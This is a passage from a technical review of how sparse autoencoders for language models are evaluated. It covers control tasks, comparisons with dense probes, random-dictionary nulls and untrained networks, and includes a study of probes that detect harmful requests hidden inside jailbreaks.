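| Readout | Upper limit on labellings (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 latent from 16,384 | 22 |
| 1 latent from 131,072 | 25 |
| 5 latents from 16,384 | 93 |
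| 20 latents from 16,384 | 144 (no restriction from the count) |
| Linear probe on 2,304 entries | 144 (every labelling, except in degenerate cases) |

Of the 22 bits for one latent, 14 come from the search and 8 from the cutoff. $k$ matters much more than width, because each additional latent adds many bits and doubling the width adds one. We therefore can't assume that the SAE's readout is simple in a comparison at $k=20$ or $k=100$. These bit counts are upper limits, and real latents overlap and are mostly zero, so we still need a control task to see what the readout does in practice.

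Twenty-two bits is far less than 144, but it can be enough for a readout to do well on a random task by using a shortcut. Suppose the texts come from ten websites and each website gets a random binary label. There are only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible assignments of labels to websites. One of the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 latents, or 72 for each assignment. The latents may not be spread evenly across the assignments, but some assignments will probably have a latent that comes close to matching them. A one-latent readout could then do well on a random task even though the latent doesn't represent the random label.

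The choice of $k$ depends on the claim. If the claim is that a single latent represents the concept, $k$ should be 1, and the natural baseline is difference-in-means with a cutoff, which also reduces each text to one number. If the claim is that a few latents suffice, one can strengthen the penalty on the dense probe's weights until the probe matches the SAE readout's accuracy on the control task, and then compare their accuracies on the real task. Both $k$ and the penalty need to be tuned on training data, since picking the best $k$ on the test set is another search.

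Reporting results at several values of $k$ is safer, because the best-scoring method can change with $k$. For a group of very similar SAEs, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found a correlation of −0.4 between the rankings at $k=1$ and $k=10$. If the dictionaries being compared differ in width, each needs its own control run, because a wider dictionary gives the search more candidate features.

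### Matching the control to the shortcut

Probes can memorize position as well as words, and Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had good reason to worry about this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They studied chains of thought, the reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer, on 25 tasks with LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each token in a chain, they copied its activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. If the model then got the answer right, they labelled the activation "recovering", and otherwise "failed". Linear probes predicted these labels for new questions with an average AUC of 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen.

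Activations from early in the chain are more often recovering than later ones. A probe could therefore predict the usual success rate for an activation's position in the chain without detecting anything else about that activation. Random labels for each word would not measure this shortcut, so Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls based on position.

In the origin control, all activations at the same position in the chain get the same random label, with the overall share of recovering labels unchanged. This control measures how well a probe can identify positions and memorize an arbitrary label for each. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among activations at the same position, separately in each fold. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer indicate which question's activation recovers the answer. A probe can beat chance on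 this control only by using the success rates.

| AUC, average over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against the within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The within-position control most directly addresses the original concern. Predicting from the real success rates at each position gives an AUC only 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, so position explains little of the probes' success. The origin control is harder to beat because it measures how well a probe could do if position completely determined the label. Some individual results are weaker than the averages. For Qwen on a task about causal judgments, the probe's AUC was 0.524, with a selectivity of 0.042 against the within-position control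 and −0.021 against the origin control.

The within-position control is a shuffle, but it is still informative because it preserves the pattern the probe might exploit. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the same principle to small networks that track a changing state, such as which brackets are open. It moves each sequence's full series of labels to another sequence, which preserves any dependence of the labels on position. On the bracket task, the control probes scored about 0.242, the same as guessing from position alone, while the real probes scored 1.000.

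The control also has to suit how the probe is used. When Mehrafarin and Konstas applied probes from one task to another, they dropped the origin control because arbitrary position labels in one task are unrelated to those in another. The within-position controls transferred with an AUC of 0.518 for LLaMA and 0.507 for Qwen, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes.

Neither control would catch a probe that only detects token type. If activations on digits recovered the answer more often than those on ordinary words, a digit detector would beat chance on the real labels but not on either control. Both selectivities would then be positive, wrongly suggesting that the probe had found more than token type. To check for this, one could shuffle the real labels among activations that share both a position and a token type, and measure how much of the probe's AUC remains.

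## The same classifier on raw activations

Control tasks measure what a classifier can learn by itself, but not whether the SAE was worth using. If a logistic regression on a few latents detects French with an AUC of 0.97, but the same kind of classifier gets 0.99 from the activations that went into the SAE, the SAE hasn't improved detection. The natural baseline for an SAE is therefore a probe on the raw activations, with the same model, layer, tokens, training and test texts, classifier and number of settings tried.

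### Changing only the representation

A researcher can give the classifier the SAE's reconstruction, its whole code, or a few latents, which makes it harder to use the same classifier on raw activations. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the cleanest choice because it has as many entries as the raw activation $x$, so the classifier and its tuning can stay the same.

A linear classifier on the whole code can do everything that one on the reconstruction can, because the decoder is linear:

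$$w\cdot\hat{x}=(W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}w)\cdot z+w\cdot b_{\text{dec}}$$

A linear classifier on the SAE's code can separate classes that a linear probe on $x$ can't. The encoder replaces negative values with zero, so a straight boundary in the code can be bent in activation space. If an SAE beats a linear probe, this extra flexibility may be the reason, so a fair comparison should include nonlinear classifiers on the raw activations.

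Sparse probing also limits the classifier to $k$ latents. If it does worse than the raw-activation baseline at small $k$, the dictionary may be poor or the concept may need more than $k$ latents.

### 113 datasets under four difficult conditions

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two representations on 113 yes-or-no datasets. These range from easy tasks, such as detecting whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as predicting whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. The researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and used the last token's activation at layer 20.

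They trained five classifiers on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For the SAEs, they used only logistic regression, on the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differ most between the classes. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. They tried ten settings for each classifier.

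With this many methods, an SAE will win somewhere by luck, but someone who needs a probe has to choose one before seeing the test scores. The researchers simulated this choice with a test they call the "quiver of arrows". Let $B$ be the set of baseline methods and $S$ the set of SAE probes. For any set of methods $M$, let $m^*(M)$ be the one with the highest AUC on validation data. The value of having SAE probes available is

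$$\Delta=\text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B\cup S)\big)-\text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B)\big).$$

If a baseline does best on the validation data, $\Delta$ is zero. If an SAE probe does best there but does worse than the baseline on the test data, $\Delta$ is negative.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers had not expected SAEs to help much here, because an SAE probe assumes that a few latents capture the concept, and that assumption helps little when there is enough data to learn the concept directly. They therefore made the tasks harder in four ways.

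| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No improvement |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No improvement |
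| Shifted inputs | Eight datasets with altered test texts, such as translations | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Often worse |

In the last two conditions the validation data are misleading, so the researchers fixed one SAE probe in advance.

The quiver test is also biased. Each added SAE probe is another chance for a lucky validation score, so adding a batch of them can lower the result even if some are good. The researchers also broke ties in favor of SAE probes, which mattered when examples were so few that several methods had perfect validation scores. But when they compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline directly on test data, without the quiver, the SAEs still did worse on average. They also found no advantage for SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, although they didn't repeat the test with shifted inputs there.

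Their preliminary results, on about 60 datasets, had looked better for SAEs, which beat the best baseline in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size. Such wins are useful only if one can predict where they will occur, and in the larger study validation data could not predict them well enough to raise average performance.

A latent can fail on shifted inputs because it is narrower than the concept. The AUC of the "living room" latent fell from 0.99 to 0.64 on French test texts because the latent is active on the English phrase but not on the French one. This problem could not be detected with English training data.

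### Which tokens the classifier sees

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They took the maximum of each latent over all the tokens in a text, and did the same with each entry of the raw activations. This suits only the SAE, because the maximum of a latent for French, for example, indicates whether French appeared anywhere in the text. A single entry of a raw activation usually has no such meaning, so its maximum is not very informative.

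Kantamneni and colleagues gave the raw activations a form of pooling that suits them better. Their probe learns one vector $q$ that determines how much each token counts and another vector $v$ that looks for the concept:

$$s=\sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot x_t),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q\cdot x_u}}$$

When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When only the SAE probes used maximum pooling, they won on 19.6%. When validation data was used to choose between pooled and last-token versions of both methods, they won on 8.7%. The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets but lists results for 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those 46. The numbers are small, but more than half of the SAE probes' wins disappeared once the dense probe could also use the whole text. On a hate speech dataset, for example, the dense probe's AUC was 0.722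 with the last token and 0.812 with learned pooling.

The same mismatch complicates the main positive result. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs for Gemma 2 models on tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic text. They summed each latent's activations over all tokens, set the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on all the resulting values. For toxicity in several languages, this gave F1 scores of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for a probe on raw activations, but that probe used only the last token. The SAE features also beat a text-only TF-IDF baseline.

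Two other differences favor the SAE in this comparison. The full code has at least 16,000 entries and is a nonlinear function of the activations, so the SAE classifier is more flexible than the linear probe. Sums over tokens also tend to grow with text length, so more latents will pass the threshold in longer texts. If toxic and harmless texts differ in length, the SAE classifier can use length to separate them more easily than a probe on the last token can.

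Pooling doesn't explain the whole disagreement between the two papers. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both studies examined pooled SAE features, and that we can't attribute the difference to the baseline without matching the model, data, feature selection and classifier. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same threshold after maximum pooling, it made their SAE probes worse. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the answer may depend on the task. The most useful missing experiment is to train a dense probe with learned pooling on their toxicity data.

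### Which layer the classifier reads

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there on average. When the paper came out, a reader objected that this could favor dense probes. The network might represent one concept with a few clean features at layer 12 and another at layer 30. A dense probe at the wrong layer can still combine many weak signals, but a probe limited to 16 latents can't. The reader suggested using validation data to choose among several layers for each method. The authors replied that they would be surprised if this made a big difference, but agreed that the fixed layer could favor dense probes somewhat.

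Nobody has measured this effect on the 113 datasets, so the objection weakens the result without overturning it. The researchers also used test scores under standard conditions to choose which SAEs and values of $k$ to keep, which introduced a small bias in the opposite direction, in favor of the SAEs.

Layers are a bigger problem in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering a model to answer in a chosen language. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 70 questions in each of 32 languages. They scored its answers by the harmonic mean of two percentages, one for how often the answers were in the target language and one for how relevant they were. They computed difference-in-means directions from both the raw activations and the SAE's code, using 10 million tokens per language. This is the steering version of the rival baseline, since both sets of directions come from the same data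 and method.

The raw direction scored 84.5 on average and the SAE direction 42.3. For French, the scores were 96.4 and 64.6. The SAE direction scored lower mostly because it changed the language less often, succeeding 29.5% of the time compared with 83.5% for the raw direction.

However, the raw direction edits layer 20 and the SAE direction edits layer 25. The researchers had SAEs for only five layers but could test the raw direction at any layer. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore conclude that the raw pipeline performed better, but that we can't attribute the 42-point gap to the SAE's representation. Layer 20 was one of the five with an SAE, so a matched comparison is possible.

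The strength of the edits is also uncertain. The list of final settings gives a strength of 5 for both methods, but the paper's text says the SAE worked best at 15. Even equal strengths wouldn't make the edits equal in size, because the decoder changes the length of the SAE's direction. The paper suggests that reconstruction error may cause the gap. But the edit adds that error back to the activation, so the error could matter only if the steering direction lacks something the dictionary fails to represent.

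Directions learned from raw activations don't always steer well either. A linear probe's direction, also applied at layer 20 with a strength of 5, scored only 48.6, though the probe had less training data.

### Harmful requests in new disguises

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published mostly negative results. They tested whether a probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B could detect that a user wants something harmful, even when the request contains a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past the model's safeguards. They expected an SAE to help because a probe on a few meaningful latents should be less able to pick up accidental cues.

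The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests came with one of four jailbreaks. Some prompts looked harmful but gave harmless instructions, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless instructions.

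A dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it almost perfectly and did well on held-out examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which keeps the classifier and the number of inputs the same. The table shows how much AUC each probe lost compared with a probe on the raw activations.

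| SAE | Training data | Test data of the same kind | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

An ordinary held-out test would have missed almost all of this loss. Smith and colleagues interpret the loss as evidence that the SAE discards relevant information. Alternatively, the reconstructions may still contain the information, but the probe learned a direction that worked only on the training distribution. One could test this by training a probe on reconstructions of the new prompts and checking whether it recovers the lost AUC.

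After these and other negative results, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, while keeping them as a tool.

### Finding flaws in a dataset

Smith and colleagues found SAEs more useful for debugging their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests was active on question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format before the final comparison, so the dense probe benefited from the SAE. Without the cleaning, it might have learned the same cues and generalized worse. Running the dense probe on the uncleaned data as well would show how much the cleaning helped.

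Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes, then looked for a baseline that could match them. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, one latent separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82. Its published description was about statistical data, but it was active mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found punctuation among the highest-scoring tokens too.

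They also examined CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that is active on ungrammatical text picked out sentences like "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. Again, logistic regression on raw activations also found mislabelled sentences.

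On the disputed sentences, the single latent agreed with the language models most often, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then logistic regression. This is misleading evidence for the SAE. The language models' answer on these sentences is always the opposite of the CoLA label, so a classifier scores well by disagreeing with CoLA. Random guessing would score 50%, while a classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would score 0%. Over all the sentences, the methods agreed with the language models about equally often, so on the undisputed ones the latent must have agreed with them less often than the other methods did.

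The SAE still has a practical advantage because websites already provide descriptions and examples for its latents. It can also list several cues separately, while a dense probe blends them into one direction, so the third most important cue might be hard to spot in the probe's top tokens. Neither study measured how long a person takes to find a flaw using each method, which is where an SAE seems most likely to do better.

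### A test with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also uses artificial activations built from known directions, as Korznikov and colleagues did. Each activation has 768 entries, and there are 16,384 features. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Logistic regression on the activations detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design.

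The probe's score is a ceiling for the SAE's. A linear classifier can recover nearly all the information about these features from the activations, so missing information can't explain the SAE's errors. But the probes had labels for every feature and the SAEs had none, so the gap of about 0.09 reflects that difference as well as the quality of the dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also chose the cutoffs differently. They tried 499 cutoffs for each probe and kept the one with the best F1 on validation data, but counted a latent as active whenever it was above zero. This can matter a great deal for rare features. Suppose a feature is present in 1% of activations and a classifier catches 97% of those. Its F1 is about 0.975 if it wrongly flags 0.02% of the other activations, but about 0.895 if it wrongly flags 0.2%. A slightly low cutoff for the latents could therefore produce a gap as large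 as the one they found. Tuning a cutoff for each latent on the same validation data would remove this difference in method.

The SAEs also had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which makes each latent more likely to mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect real networks to have more features than any SAE has latents. A wider SAE might do better, but their result is more relevant to current SAEs if they are right.

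### Losing at prediction

A lower AUC does not mean that a dictionary is harder to understand. Replacing every latent's description with nonsense would leave the dictionary's AUC unchanged. The dense probe for harmful requests had an AUC of 0.999, but a reader cannot tell from that score what the probe responds to.

Even if every latent matched a feature that the network uses and had an accurate description, a probe on the latents could still do worse than one on raw activations. "Harmful intent" might be a mixture of dozens of these features, with weights that depend on what the labellers consider harmful. A probe limited to 16 latents would have to leave some out, while a dense probe could combine them all in one direction. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the network's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

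The losses do count against one argument for SAEs, which is that if latents correspond closely to the concepts people care about, a probe built on them should need fewer examples, tolerate more wrong labels and generalize better to new kinds of text. Researchers tested these predictions on tasks they had chosen to favor SAEs, and the advantage didn't appear. Smith and colleagues can't tell whether their SAEs failed to learn the right features or whether the network has no simple feature for harmful intent. The artificial data make the first explanation more plausible, because the SAEs recovered the concepts imperfectly even though each one was a single direction.

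These results, like the detection results in AxBench, support starting with a probe on raw activations when labels are already available. They don't measure how well a method finds unnamed concepts, because every prediction task here began with a label.

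## Random dictionaries and untrained models

A probe on raw activations shows whether a simpler method would have done as well as the SAE, while a floor baseline tests whether the score depends on learning at all. The researcher replaces learned values in the dictionary or the network with random ones and computes the score again. If the score is evidence of learned structure, it should fall clearly.

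The best-known tests of this kind come from research on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that highlight the pixels behind a classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and recomputed the maps. They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of normal classifiers. Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant, stayed the same however many layers were random, so they can't explain what the classifier learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a classifier.

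For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the saliency maps. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomized many layers, and the rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed high when it ignored plus and minus signs. When it included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. Scores for SAEs also differ in whether they detect a lack of training.

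### Why neurons and principal components are not enough

Early SAE papers, including one by Cunningham and colleagues, used weaker baselines. Karvonen and colleagues later found that Gemma Scope SAEs had consistently higher autointerp scores than neurons, principal components and single entries of the activation vector. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that the activity of SAE latents differed more distinctly between concepts than that of neurons in the same models.

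These results are useful for deciding which units to examine. They don't show that the SAE's training found the right directions, because latents are also far more numerous than neurons and, unlike them, almost always zero. A unit that is active on one token in a hundred may be easier to describe than one that is always nonzero, regardless of direction. To isolate the effect of the learned directions, the SAE has to be compared with a null dictionary, which has the same width and sparsity but random values in place of some of what the SAE would learn.

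### Three null dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues built three random-dictionary baselines in February 2026. In the frozen decoder, every latent's decoder vector is a fixed random direction, and training adjusts the encoder. In the frozen encoder, every latent responds to a fixed random direction, and training adjusts only its cutoff and decoder vector. In the soft-frozen decoder, training can rotate the decoder vectors, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

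The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of web text. The nulls and the ordinary SAEs used the same data, in the same order, and the same training settings. The researchers repeated the comparison at layer 19 and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives averages over three runs at layer 12 for BatchTopK, an SAE design that keeps the largest entries across a batch of tokens. In these runs, about 160 latents were active per token.

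| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k=1 | Sparse probing, k=5 | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Guessing, or no edit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on autointerp (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, these scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but does badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.73 on editing, reaches only 0.66 on probing. The soft-frozen decoder also has the autointerp score closest to the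 trained SAE's, 0.88 in the paper's results.

The two fully frozen nulls do much worse on some scores. With JumpReLU, a design that learns a cutoff for each latent, the frozen decoder explains 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents have an autointerp score above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. In comparisons with each null across layers, models and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per dictionary, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

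At layer 19 and on Llama, the editing scores of trained SAEs and nulls are close because editing barely works with any of the dictionaries. Trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53, and the nulls scored 0.48 to 0.52. One null on Llama had evidently collapsed during training, since it explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it still scored 0.485 on editing.

### Which half of the SAE a score uses

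Autointerp and sparse probing use only the code $z$, which the encoder computes. The decoder affects these scores only by shaping the encoder during training. The "random" dictionary that scored 0.69 has a fully trained encoder with about 170 million weights, so the frozen encoder is the more direct null for these two scores. It did clearly worse than the trained SAE.

The frozen encoder also did far better than chance. Its probing accuracy is 0.138 above guessing, which is 62% of the trained SAE's margin of 0.221. Random directions can score this well because probing uses the labels to pick the best of 73,728 latents. Korznikov and colleagues likewise conclude that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores. The evidence for learned features is therefore the trained SAE's 0.08 lead over the frozen encoder, since its accuracy of 0.72 shows little by itself.

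Editing uses both the encoder, which supplies the copied values, and the decoder, which returns them to the activation. The researchers followed the SAEBench version, in which a mask trained on 7,000 examples determines which latents to copy, so a good choice among many latents can help a weak dictionary. That version also leaves out the reconstruction error, which other SAEBench tests add back after an edit, so a null that reconstructs poorly damages the activation even where the edit should change nothing. One version of the frozen encoder explained only 11% of the variance and scored 0.400, below the 0.5 scored by leaving the activation unchanged. Poor reconstruction may explain some of the nulls' deficit on editing, and adding the error back for every dictionary would show how much.

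### How random is a vector at cosine 0.8?

The soft-frozen decoder provides the most striking results, so it matters how much its vectors can learn. Let $u$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. Training can turn the decoder vector to

$$w=0.8\,u+0.6\,f,$$

which has length 1 and satisfies the constraint, since $w\cdot u=0.8$. Its cosine with the feature is $w\cdot f=0.6$. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is $1/48\approx 0.02$ for Gemma's 2,304 entries. The constrained vector can therefore match a feature it had nothing to do with about 29 times better than a random vector typically would.

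Some starting directions are luckier than others. The best of 73,728 random vectors has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given feature. If $\rho$ is the starting cosine and $\tau$ the minimum that the constraint allows, with $\rho<\tau$, the highest cosine that training can reach is

$$\tau\rho+\sqrt{1-\tau^2}\,\sqrt{1-\rho^2},$$

or about 0.67 for $\tau=0.8$ and $\rho=0.09$. In a fully frozen decoder, the closest vector stays at 0.09.

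Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't align with real features. They calculate that the chance of any starting vector having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. This argument is sound against exact alignment, but an imperfect match may be enough to produce the scores. In the example above, the leftover $0.8\,u$ has a typical cosine of about 0.02 with any other feature, so $w$ aligns noticeably only with $f$.

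The researchers also tightened the constraint. The table adds the reachable cosine to their results, and a last row for a frozen decoder that started from the same kind of random directions. (The frozen decoder in the earlier table started from directions drawn to match the spread of real activations, which already gives it some information about the network.)

| Minimum cosine with the start | Reachable cosine with a feature at right angles to it | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k=1 | Editing |
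|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues interpret the small changes between 0.80 and 0.95 as evidence that the scores are insensitive to learned directions. But even at 0.95, a vector can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a new feature, 15 times the typical random value. When the vectors can't move at all, the editing score drops to 0.562, which is more than the variation between runs. The differences among the constrained versions are within that variation. Probing shows no such trend, as expected, because its score doesn't use the decoder.

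The researchers chose the constraint because ordinary SAEs seemed to change little during training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder vectors were still close to their starting directions. After 10%, the cosines between the vectors and their starting directions were concentrated near 0.8. This supports the idea that small changes in direction account for most of an SAE's performance, but by the same calculation, a vector with a cosine of 0.8 may already have learned a good deal.

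So the claim that nearly random directions are as good as learned ones for editing doesn't hold up. The evidence that random parts can produce high probing scores and good reconstruction is still valid, because it doesn't rely on the soft-frozen decoder.

### Good reconstruction from random directions

A rough calculation shows why explained variance has such a high floor. Suppose activations have no preferred directions, and someone rebuilds one by repeatedly adding the best-matching random vector. Each step uses a vector with a cosine of about 0.09 to what remains, which removes $0.09^2\approx 0.8\%$ of the remaining squared length. After 160 steps, the unexplained share is

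$$(1-0.0081)^{160}\approx 0.27.$$

With 160 active latents, a random dictionary could thus explain about 73% of the variance if its vectors were selected this well. The frozen decoder's encoder, which selects them in a single pass, explains 43–57%. With 20 active latents, the 73% estimate drops to 15%. The experiments covered 80 to 320 active latents, so the nulls may do much worse against sparser SAEs, and anyone using this baseline should match the sparsity of the SAE they are comparing it with.

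The synthetic test supports the same point. Three of the four SAE designs reconstructed well but missed over 90% of the true directions, where a direction counted as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. These three designs recovered almost only the most frequent directions. When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions.

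An untrained dictionary would recover almost no features, because in 100 dimensions the closest of 3,200 random vectors has a cosine of about a third with a given feature. JumpReLU and BatchTopK therefore learned the 225 to 297 directions they found, even though these are a small part of the total.

The ceiling may also be below 100%. A rule of thumb from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse sums from few measurements, is that finding 20 active directions among 3,200 takes about $2\times 20\times\ln(3{,}200/20)\approx 200$ measurements, but these activations have only 100 entries. Even an SAE that started with the true directions might often activate the wrong ones, so its score would be a useful ceiling. TopK, which recovered 43%, had no comparable advantage on Gemma, where its nulls came about as close to the trained version as the other designs' nulls did.

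In the first version of the paper, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The later version presents the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and states that they are not a verdict on SAEs in general. The evidence fits the later version better. That version recommends training all three nulls alongside any new design and interpreting the gaps separately for each score.

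### Networks that have learned nothing

The null dictionaries are all applied to a trained network. Another baseline is an ordinary SAE trained on a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised 2026) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers used the networks as they were before training. They also took trained networks and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in one version keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a control, they used the trained network but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, even when the token was repeated.

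They then described 100 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions by "fuzzing", in which a language model uses the description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random networks did relatively worse in the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier study of a one-layer network where autointerp scores did separate trained from random weights.

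A random network can produce readable latents because it preserves information about its input. If the input is a sparse sum $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ is mostly zeros, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z.$$

The sparse code is the same although the directions are different, so an SAE can find a latent for each common word even in an untrained network. The paper's examples from random networks include latents that are active on "trainers", "papers", "small" and "tasks". Its toy experiments suggest that random layers may also make their inputs sparser, but the paper does not determine which effect matters more.

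To distinguish these latents from more abstract ones, the researchers measured how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token $t$ in its most active passages, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t .$$

A latent that is active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose with depth. In random networks, it was generally lower, and high-entropy latents tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained networks had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. High entropy alone was not enough to identify these latents, because it was also high in the noise control, where the descriptions failed.

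### Why SAEBench found clear gaps

Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison using other scores and got a different overall result. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of both untrained and trained versions of Pythia-1B.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Trained network clearly better |
| Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier | Trained network clearly better |
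| Preserving the network's predictions | Trained network clearly better |
| Autointerp | Trained network slightly better |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Random network better |

The last score measures whether deleting the latents for one class harms only the probe for that class. Karvonen and colleagues warn against giving the reversal much weight, because probes on the random network start from a much lower accuracy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also finds both this score and the score for unwanted cues unreliable at their usual settings. Preserving predictions is also a questionable comparison, since a random network's predictions are almost arbitrary. Sparse probing is therefore the best evidence for a clear gap.

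The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both found little difference in autointerp scores. Karvonen and colleagues think the scoring method may explain part of the difference, since their judge classified whole passages instead of marked tokens. But the fuzzing study also tested whole-passage classification, and trained and random networks still looked similar on Pythia-1B.

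Sample size is another possible reason. SAEBench normally scores 1,000 latents per SAE, while the other study sampled 100. If scores vary between latents with a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.021 with 100 latents each and 0.007 with 1,000. A gap of 0.02 would be easy to miss in the smaller sample. SAEBench's autointerp score also has a high floor. A judge that always answers "inactive" would get about 71% right, because 10 of the 14 passages in each latent's test are random and the latent is usually inactive on them.

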